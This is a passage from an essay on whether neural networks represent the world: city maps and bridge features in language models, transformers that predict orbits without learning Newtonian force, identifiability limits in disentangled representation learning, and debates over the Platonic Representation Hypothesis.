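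Mallory also argues against looking for one format throughout a network. Some representations are *nominal*, like the numbers on football shirts. Token 501, for example, need not be more similar to token 502 than to token 9,000. Other representations are *analogue*, meaning that their structure mirrors structure in the world. An analogue representation is *structural* only when computations use the relations in it. By these definitions, the map in Llama-2 has an analogue structure, but it is still unclear whether it is a structural representation. The presence of attention heads is not enough to show that it is, because the learned weights that produce q and k may not use location at all.

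Artiga doubts that structural representations form a distinct kind, and sets out five definitions of them, from loose to strict. The loosest includes simple detectors such as the cricket's cell. The strictest also requires a component that responds to the relations, a variety of mathematical operations, and offline use. Cells in a rat's hippocampus appear to meet the strictest definition, since they can fire in the order of a route before the rat sets off. But on Artiga's view, features such as offline use, more than the structural match, make the rat's map a clear case of representation, and these features do not reliably occur together. If Artiga is right, showing that a language model uses geographical distances would tell us something about its abilities, such as whether it could plan an unfamiliar route, but would not explain why its activations are about places.

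### Being wrong about a bridge

Harding's third condition separates representation from mere information. A warm rock carries information about temperature just as a thermometer does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that a representation, unlike information in this sense, can be false, and considers the natural reply that the thermometer has a function the rock lacks.

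Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another red suspension bridge. This is an error if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it represents red suspension bridges. We can't tell which it represents from the correlation between its activity and its inputs alone, because the Lisbon photograph is one of the cases that make up that correlation.

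*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that a state misrepresents something only if it is wrong by the system's own standards, without an outside interpreter to judge it. A language model that predicts the next token well seems to make no mistake by its own standards. If most texts put a village in the wrong province and a model's activations match those texts, a geographer would call this an error, but the model still predicts the texts correctly.

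The Lisbon case is less of a problem. A model that represented the photograph as showing San Francisco would predict its caption badly, so the activation would also be a mistake by the standard of prediction. By this standard, a model can be wrong about the world, but only where the error would make it worse at predicting accurate text.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the third condition. It attributes to Harding and the philosopher Nicholas Shea the idea that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, and argues that neither explains anything by itself. For example, a model might represent Lyon's location correctly and still answer wrongly because of a fault in a later layer. This is a good reason not to require researchers to produce an error before calling something a representation. But if error were impossible even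 in principle, nothing would distinguish representing a bridge from correlating with one.

### Function and history

Fred Dretske tried to explain error by how a state was acquired. Roughly, a state represents whatever it indicated while the system was learning, and later activity without that thing is an error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* describes this as the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information, but says it has difficulty with the learning period. A neural network does have a definite learning period, which ends when its weights stop changing, but during that period the bridge feature's activity would have correlated with both the bridge and words about it.

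Shea's 2018 account adds a role for function. On this account, a state's content comes from the correlation or structural correspondence that explains how the system performs its functions, and the system gets those functions from a history such as natural selection or learning. For structural correspondences, Shea also requires that the relations between states affect later computation or behaviour.

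Training gives a language model the function of predicting the next token. Suppose its activations for "Lyon" help it to predict "Rhône". One explanation is that the two words often occur together. A longer explanation adds that they do so because the river runs through the city. If the explanation has to include the river, there is some reason to say that the activations represent the city; otherwise, they need only represent patterns in text.

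Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière favour the longer explanation. They ask how a network's vectors can be about things outside language without people reading that meaning into them, which they call the *vector grounding problem*. On their account, a vector refers to something if it carries information about it through suitable causal connections and has been selected for carrying that information. The causal chain can run through people who see the bridge and write about it. Selection is clearest when developers train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, since raters may reward true statements about the world over false ones. Mollo and Millière think that training on text alone can sometimes be enough too.

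Critics reply that text-only training supplies no such link. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The loss compares each predicted token with the actual token in the text, not with the place the text describes. If every text called the Golden Gate Bridge green, training would reward "green". If someone repainted the bridge and no text mentioned it, training would still reward the old colour.

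This reply shows that the network is connected to the bridge through text, but so is a person who has only read about the bridge, and that person can still refer to it. A causal chain through text therefore does not rule out reference. The comparison is imperfect, because readers have other contact with the world and usually intend to use a name as other people do. Critics can also still ask what selected the network's states to carry information about the bridge rather than about the text.

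Llama-2's map and Claude 3 Sonnet's bridge feature may differ in whether they refer to something in the world. Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama-2, which took only text and weren't trained on people's ratings, so the strongest part of Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't apply to them. Claude 3 Sonnet was trained further on feedback and could process photographs. If someone repainted the bridge, new photographs would show the change even if nobody wrote about it. The case for reference is therefore stronger for the bridge feature than for any point on Llama-2's map, although researchers didn't find the feature by looking for map-like structure.

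## A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

Unlike the locations of the world's cities, the motion of planets follows a short formula. Researchers can therefore ask whether a network that predicts planets' positions also contains the quantities in that formula, particularly force.

### Two models of one orbit

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move along ellipses with the sun at one focus. If a is half the length of the ellipse, e is its eccentricity (0 for a circle) and θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach, its distance from the sun is

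r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

Kepler added a rule for how fast the planet moves along the ellipse. Isaac Newton later derived such orbits from a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and G is a constant.

Kepler's and Newton's models can agree about every past and future position of a single planet, but nothing in Kepler's ellipse corresponds to force or to the sun's mass. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's model would give the planet's new path, while an astronomer with only Kepler's model would have to observe the new orbit first. Accurate forecasts of ordinary orbits therefore can't show which model a network has learned. The two grades networks raised the same problem, since they agreed on every student and could be distinguished only by testing them on impossible ones.

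### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They gave the planets orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars and left out the pull between planets, which is tiny. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observations of position, a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position.

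The predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stayed where it was.

The team then used an *inductive bias probe*, which, unlike the probes in earlier sections, does not read activations. It tests how a network fills in the gaps when it learns a new task from a few examples:

1. Choose a world model, with a rule that assigns a state of the world to each input.
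2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same prediction from each copy, and whether inputs with different states often get different ones.

In one test, a counter moves along a line of five squares, and each sequence lists its steps. From square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to square 2, while "right, right, right" leads to square 4. Copies of the network are then trained further, each on a dataset that labels the squares 0 or 1 at random. If the network extrapolates from the counter's position, every copy will give the first two sequences the same label, and about half of the copies will give the third sequence that label too. Before this extra training, the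 top prediction of a transformer trained on such sequences was always a legal step. But it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For the orbits, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with a weighted sum of these quantities as the output. Because the state now varied continuously, they compared the copies' predictions with those of a model that received the true state. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits whose states were very different, and its predictions differed between orbits in nearly the same state.

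### Five laws of gravity

The team also trained the network to predict force directly. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, here by combining addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five random samples of predictions, which they called galaxies:

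| Source | Formula for force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Newton's force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, but three of the five formulas don't include distance. The formula for galaxy 2 always gives a value between 0.54 and 1. The team also ran symbolic regression on predictions from a simple method that was given the true states and averaged the two most similar known cases. This recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search was capable of finding the right answer.

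A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its own mass hardly affects its path. One might therefore object that the task was impossible, because the network could not have learned the mass from the path. The team partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every system in the test, which is enough to fix a constant factor. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula they recovered from it, m₁/eʳ, does give a force that weakens with distance, but it is still wrong.

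Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This conclusion may be too strong, because the five samples were random draws from one network's predictions. It seems more likely that those predictions follow no short formula and the search returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample.

### Directions without a map

Vafa and other co-authors had already reported a similar gap between prediction and structure in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on routes they had constructed between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions between intersections and usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the team reconstructed from the networks' predictions bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

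A network can give good directions even when its predictions imply a wrong map, because a route needs only one legal turn at each intersection. Suppose the network allows a left turn after one route to an intersection but not after another route to the same intersection. No street map fits both predictions, but a passenger on either route may still reach the destination. Another test compares routes that end at different intersections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the taxi data, describes a measure based on turns that are legal after only one of two routes. The network passes if it gives such a turn a probability above 1 percent after the route that makes it legal and below 1 percent after the other.

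Some of the errors may have come from difficulty planning long trips. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore tested networks only on trips that required no more planning than those in training, so that inconsistencies would be better evidence of a faulty map. It also used 48 layers instead of the original 12. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while wider layers made almost no difference. The original networks may have been too shallow to keep track of a position through many turns.

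### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. They simplified the data to one planet at a time orbiting a sun of fixed mass, and made three changes.

They began with the 7,000 bins. The original network started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. A linear probe on the trained network's bin vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that

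1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large. For the orbits, they replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

Continuous coordinates caused a different problem. When the network used its own predictions as inputs, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The team fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

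Finally, they reduced the number of earlier positions available to the network from 100 to two. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + F Δt²

for a planet of mass 1. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, where the sun's pull is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its x-coordinate goes from 0.980 to 1. With no force, the next value would be 1.020, but the actual value is 0.980. The difference of −0.040 is the force, −1, times 0.2².

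To see what each network had learned, the team trained linear probes on many of its internal variables and reported the best R² for each quantity. For the ellipse, they probed for the lengths of its two axes and for a vector that gives its orientation and eccentricity.

| Earlier positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

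With only the first two changes, the network's variables resembled Kepler's. Newton's variables appeared clearly only when the third change was added. The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that represents force less well.

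The score for force is partly due to the set-up. When a network receives only two positions, its prediction differs from a straight-line continuation by the force times 0.04. A linear probe can therefore recover the force's x and y components from any layer that holds an accurate prediction and both inputs. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of these quantities, so its high score is better evidence. But the sun's mass never varied, so the network did not have to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the network could apply what it had learned to new tasks.

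Limiting the network to two positions also builds some physics into it. Kieval counts this sort of theory-based constraint as a defeasible reason to trust a network. The constraint is modest compared with the one Pablo Lemos and colleagues used in 2023 to recover the law of gravity, when they imposed Newton's laws of motion on their network.

### A smooth law in straight pieces

A simple network whose units replace negative numbers with zero computes a *piecewise-linear* function, one that divides the possible inputs into regions and is linear within each. Newton's law is a smooth curve, so one might doubt that such a network could model it.

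Freeborn addresses this worry in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He holds that a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorizing examples, stable bridge principles connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. The tracking can be approximate, and the model needs to preserve only the relations that matter for the property. One way to test whether a system has merely memorized examples is to change something irrelevant. For example, rotating a whole solar system by 90 degrees should not change the predicted strength of a force.

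By this standard, the straight pieces are not a problem in themselves. A single straight line from r = 1 to r = 2 approximates 1/r² poorly, giving 0.625 at r = 1.5 instead of 0.444. Ten shorter lines keep the error below 0.01 across that range. Straight pieces can also preserve some properties exactly. Freeborn trained a small network on a formula for a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, and it learned a surface made of flat pieces that still had exactly one hole.

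The trouble begins outside the range of the data. If the last of the ten lines continues to r = 3, it gives about −0.02 instead of 0.111, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away. A network can therefore track a smooth law well enough to model it within a range while containing nothing that extends the law beyond that range. (Transformers are not strictly piecewise linear, because attention multiplies activations together, but they too can fit a law only where they have data.)

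For Freeborn, understanding is relative to a property and comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used, could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between recorded positions. Kepler could derive those positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force. Freeborn trained two networks on some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to Mars's position in the sky and captured patterns such as its periodic backward motion, but it had no variable for the shape of the orbit. The other had to express its predictions through an ellipse, and it learned an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn admits that the second network did not discover the ellipse, because he had built it in.

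On this account, Vafa's transformer may well understand where planets will be, but the force tests give no reason to think it understands why they move as they do. Freeborn's requirement of adequacy for a purpose helps make sense of this verdict, because a model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. An astronomer pointing a telescope needs only the planets' positions, but predicting what would happen around a heavier star requires knowing the force.

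### Encoded but not used

A defender of the orbit network can reply that its failure to transfer shows only that it didn't use the relevant variables on the new task, and that it may still encode them. When a network learns a new task from 100 examples, it may rely on whichever existing variables fit those examples most easily and leave others in its activations unused.

The results for Othello support this reply. Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly from networks trained on random games. Yet Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer did no better on the inductive bias probe than one with random initial weights. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart, while the untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. Its predictions for two different boards were more alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves, so it seemed to extrapolate from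 the moves instead of the full board. But when the team trained both networks to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained one got 95.6 percent right and the other 75.4 percent. The pretrained network must have contained something useful about the board that the probe's small random datasets did not reveal.

The team also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. Newton's law appears in many texts of the kind these models learned from, so it is more likely that they didn't apply the law than that they had never learned it.

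The reply is weaker for the orbit network. With a fixed sun, force depends only on a planet's position, and any network that predicts orbits accurately contains information about position. A sufficiently flexible probe could therefore compute the force from almost any such network, which is why Li and colleagues restricted their definition of a world model to simple functions. Liu and colleagues found that even position was hard to read linearly from the original network's bin vectors, and they argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot recover distances, let alone forces. But the original network's later layers may have contained a better map, since its predictions were far more precise than one would expect from the bin vectors.

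Conversely, finding force with a probe does not show that a network uses it. An intervention could test whether the network with two input positions does. If it does, doubling the force along the direction that the probe found should move the predicted next x-coordinate in the circular orbit example from 0.980 to 0.940. If the prediction stayed at 0.980, the network would be encoding force without using it even to predict orbits. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so nobody yet knows which would happen.

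## When learned variables match the real causes of an image

Researchers knew to look for force in the orbit networks because Newton's formula contains it. A more ambitious aim is to train a network so that its variables correspond to the causes of its data, without specifying those causes in advance. Researchers test methods for this on synthetic images whose causes they chose themselves. In dSprites, a standard dataset, each image shows one simple shape, which a program draws from set values for its type, size, rotation and position.

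The usual network for this task is a *variational autoencoder*. Its first half, the encoder, reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Training also encourages the numbers to be statistically independent. Researchers hope that one number will come to track size, another rotation, and so on. They call such variables *disentangled*, meaning that a change in one cause changes only one variable. A user could then interpret the network elementwise, with each variable standing for one cause.

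### A rotation that no image can reveal

Suppose only two causes vary, a shape's size z₁ and its horizontal position z₂. Both are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 (so a size of 0 means average size). Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original pair. If one decoder generates images from z₁ and z₂, another can rotate u₁ and u₂ back and generate the same images with the same probabilities.

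| Image | Size and position (z₁, z₂) | Rotated pair (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Large shape in the centre | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| The same shape, moved right | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Only the position differs between the two images, but both rotated variables change. Collecting more images would not help distinguish the two descriptions, because both imply the same frequency for every possible image.

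Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this result. For two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix them that leave their distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. The factors need not be normally distributed. For example, one can mix two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 by converting each to a normal variable, rotating the pair and converting back. A 45-degree rotation turns (0.84, 0.50) into (0.76, 0.76).

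Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for *nonlinear independent component analysis* (nonlinear ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. The sources lack *identifiability*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine them. In the linear case, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources, the sources are identifiable provided that they are not normally distributed.

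The theorem implies that images alone cannot single out size and position as the right variables. With labels, a linear probe could easily recover size from the rotated pair, since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so the theorem is compatible with successful probes such as those on Othello-GPT. It covers arbitrary ways of generating images, but real images may have special structure. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires an inductive bias in the learning method that suits the data.

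### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time had such a bias. They trained variational autoencoders with six methods on seven sets of images, including dSprites and pictures of cars. For each method they tried six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random starting points per strength, for a total of 12,600 combinations. They then used the known causes of the images to score the networks for disentanglement.

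On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. The method and the strength of the penalty together explained 59 percent, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one because it had a luckier starting point.

Researchers could tolerate this if they could recognize the good runs, but nothing that Locatello and colleagues could measure without labels identified them reliably. They also tested whether settings that had scored well would do so again. A setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a random choice 80.7 percent of the time when the images and scoring method stayed the same, 59.3 percent when the images changed, and 54.9 percent when both changed.

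These results are from 2019 and cover methods that learn from images alone. They mean that finding one network to be well disentangled is poor evidence that another will be, even if the same code produced both. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples, although this was one of the main reasons for wanting disentangled variables.

### What makes the causes recoverable

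*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) explains that restoring identifiability requires restricting how the causes combine into an image, assuming more about their distribution, or both.

Suppose the images come in two labelled batches. In the first, size and position both have variance 1. In the second, size has variance 4 and position still has variance 1. Size and position are independent within each batch. In the second batch, however, the rotated variables each have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Someone who assumes that the causes are independent within every batch can therefore reject the rotated pair.

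The batch label is an *auxiliary variable*, and the recording time could serve as one too. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) allows the sources to depend on such a variable but requires them to be independent once its value is known. Two batches rule out this rotation, but more variety is needed to rule out every nonlinear mixture. If the auxiliary variable changes the sources in sufficiently diverse ways, the data determine the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each, so a network might return the cube of the size instead of the size. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the original results assume unlimited data and don't establish how many images are enough.

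*Interventions* on the causes provide stronger information. Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2023, with the following assumptions:

- Each cause is a weighted sum of the causes that influence it, plus independent normal noise.
- A fixed function, which may be nonlinear, turns the causes into an image. It adds no randomness and never produces the same image from different causes.
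- For every cause, there is a set of images in which somebody intervened on that cause alone.

With unlimited data, these assumptions determine what the causes are and which ones influence which others, but not the order or scale of the variables. For example, the learner's first variable might equal three times the position, and its second might equal half the size. This is harmless because the user's interpretation can supply the order and scale, much as it supplied the scale for Phillips and Newlyn's machine.

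Other methods use *paired views*. Two photographs of an object taken from different places might share its size and colour but not its position in the frame. A method by Dingling Yao and colleagues recovers whatever the views share, but only as a block, up to a reversible transformation. Here, the method would separate size and colour from position but could leave size and colour mixed with each other.

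Another approach is to assume *sparse change*, meaning that few causes change at a time. In the table above, moving the shape changes one of the original variables but both of the rotated ones, so a learner that minimizes the number of changes would choose size and position. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applied this idea to biology. But if the shape always grew as it moved right, the same assumption might lead the learner to wrongly combine size and position into a single variable.

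### A real device with five causes

Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a real tunnel with red, green and blue lights at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, and a camera that photographs the light coming through. A computer sets the five causes, which are the brightness of each colour and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂. The physics is simple, since the light that passes through is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), apart from a small constant.

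They first tested the method Buchholz and colleagues based on their theorem, using 10,000 images for each of the five interventions and 10,000 without any. The variables it learned had an average correlation of only 0.285 with the true causes, where 1 is perfect. On images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel, the average was 0.891. Random noise in the lights and the camera probably explains the difference. This noise violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the real images and the low correlation doesn't disprove it.

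The method based on paired views received a photograph and a sensor's reading of one filter's angle. The reading was almost identical to the true angle, so the angle was exactly what the two views shared, but the method still failed to extract it from the photograph. A third method, which used a sequence of images and a record of which cause had changed at each step, did badly on both real and simulated images. Removing the noise made little difference in these two cases, so the problem seems to lie at least partly in the training.

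The data contained enough information to recover the angles, because a network of the same design did so when Gamella and colleagues trained it on the correct answers. The test covered only three methods, so newer ones may do better. But the tunnel is much simpler than most things scientists would want to study this way, and a method that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a living cell.

Cells are nevertheless a main target of current work. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports recovering causes with an R² between 0.959 and 0.998, but these scores come from a nonlinear probe applied to synthetic images with known causes. If such a probe can take several variables as input together, it can undo a rotation, so the 45-degree pair would score a perfect 1. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines the scores that researchers use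 to measure this kind of recovery and finds that each one fails in at least one common setting.

### Whether different networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are becoming more alike, and propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If data alone do not determine a network's variables, one might instead expect independently trained networks to have quite different ones. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and it treats photographs and texts as the shadows.

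Huh and colleagues used images with captions to compare a vision network with a language network. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar activations in the vision network. They then found the ten other captions with the most similar activations to its caption in the language network, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten images. If two did, the score for that image was 0.2. The final score is the average over all images.

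Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Across 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more with vision networks, even though the language models had learned from text alone. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or simply poor agreement.

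They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world of separate events. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. At the optimum, the dot product of the activations for observations a and b is

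f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the first term is log 4. Suppose every event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. The images then occur together as often as the captions do, so both networks learn the same dot products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in practice. A caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and no photograph can convey what the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" means.

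Even if this argument worked perfectly, it would not solve the problem of rotation, because rotating all the activations leaves every dot product unchanged. The two images in the earlier table have a dot product of 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 in the original variables and 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1 in the rotated ones. Two networks could therefore match completely on this measure even if only one had a separate variable for size. Like the dissimilarity tables for monkeys' brains, this kind of convergence could support claims about a whole layer but not about its parts.

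### How much agreement there is

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity are biased towards large networks. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities between images in one network with those in another. Even for unrelated activations, its score grows with the number of units relative to the number of images. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 possible pairs of layers, so the best match can be high by chance.

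Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and recomputing the best match many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, and afterwards only 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

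This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, so it remains open whether networks converge on global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures in these comparisons differ both in scale and in what they compare.

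A more serious problem is that, with 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 percent of the collection and may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more images. The score for one pairing of a vision network with a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision networks or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the method could detect agreement where it existed. In a large collection, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with photographs of other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others that name the same model of car.

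The agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions does not explain the whole gap. Recent language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

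Some agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Some of the 0.864 could be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but the result still shows that a high score can reflect a shared design. Comparisons between very different designs, such as vision and language networks, are therefore more informative.

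### Agreement about what?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that networks are surprisingly similar but notes that researchers have not agreed on what they converge to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that measuring similarity cannot settle this. They rely on Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*, which is that what activates a state does not settle what the state represents. For example, if the Golden Gate Bridge feature is also active on a photograph of the red bridge in Lisbon, its activity does not settle whether it represents only the Golden Gate Bridge or either bridge.

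A second network does not solve the problem, because the Lisbon photograph could activate a corresponding feature in both networks and both could still be wrong. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To go further, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, find out how later parts of the network use them, and show how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

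Landau and Keren cite the work of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the problem, but that work is about chance similarity between two networks, not about which thing in the world a state represents. Their main argument doesn't depend on this example.

Agreement between models still makes it less likely that a structure is an accident of one training run, which is a concern given how much the random starting point mattered in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues. But it can't rule out an error that comes from the data. If two skin-cancer classifiers learned from the same clinics' photographs, both might group moles by the ink around them, and they would then agree more closely than if only one did.

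### Structural realism about learned variables

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view that science is converging on the truth. But many successful theories turned out to be about things that don't exist. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall responded to this problem by defending *structural realism*, the view that science gets the structure right even when it is wrong about the things that have that structure. For example, Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an invisible ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects.

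A structural realist about networks could accept the relations that many networks share and remain neutral about their individual variables. This position would suit the rotation example, where both pairs have the same dot products. Newman's objection that bare structure is too easy to find also applies here. Identifiability results can justify a stronger claim than structural realism makes, because interventions can determine the variables themselves up to order and scale.

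In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) asked which views of this kind machine-learning researchers take for granted. Culcu classified papers by whether they treat neurons and features as things in their own right or only as nodes in a system, and by whether they describe structure as discovered or imposed. Papers that describe structure as discovered are further divided by whether they treat it as an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object.

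| Position | Claim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Structures exist in nature and science discovers them | 0 |
| Structural idealism | People impose structures on experience to organize and predict it | 3 |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structures exist, and objects are just nodes in them | 1 |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | Objects exist, but their positions in an abstract structure define them | 1 |

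Culcu takes this as a sign that the field treats networks as tools for building useful representations, not for discovering truths. Five papers are too few to establish that. If 30 percent of all papers were realist, a random sample of five would contain none about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The sample was also not random. Culcu chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow, and classified them alone. Most of them concern interpretability or explanation. Huh and colleagues would probably have counted as realists, because they write that networks are recovering ever better representations of the actual world.

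Poldrack (2020) argues explicitly for realism in *The physics of representation*. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible values, which allows far more images than there are atoms in the universe. No system could learn the right response to each image separately. Poldrack argues that networks recognize objects because their inductive biases reflect the structure of the physical world, and that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations that reflect this structure too.

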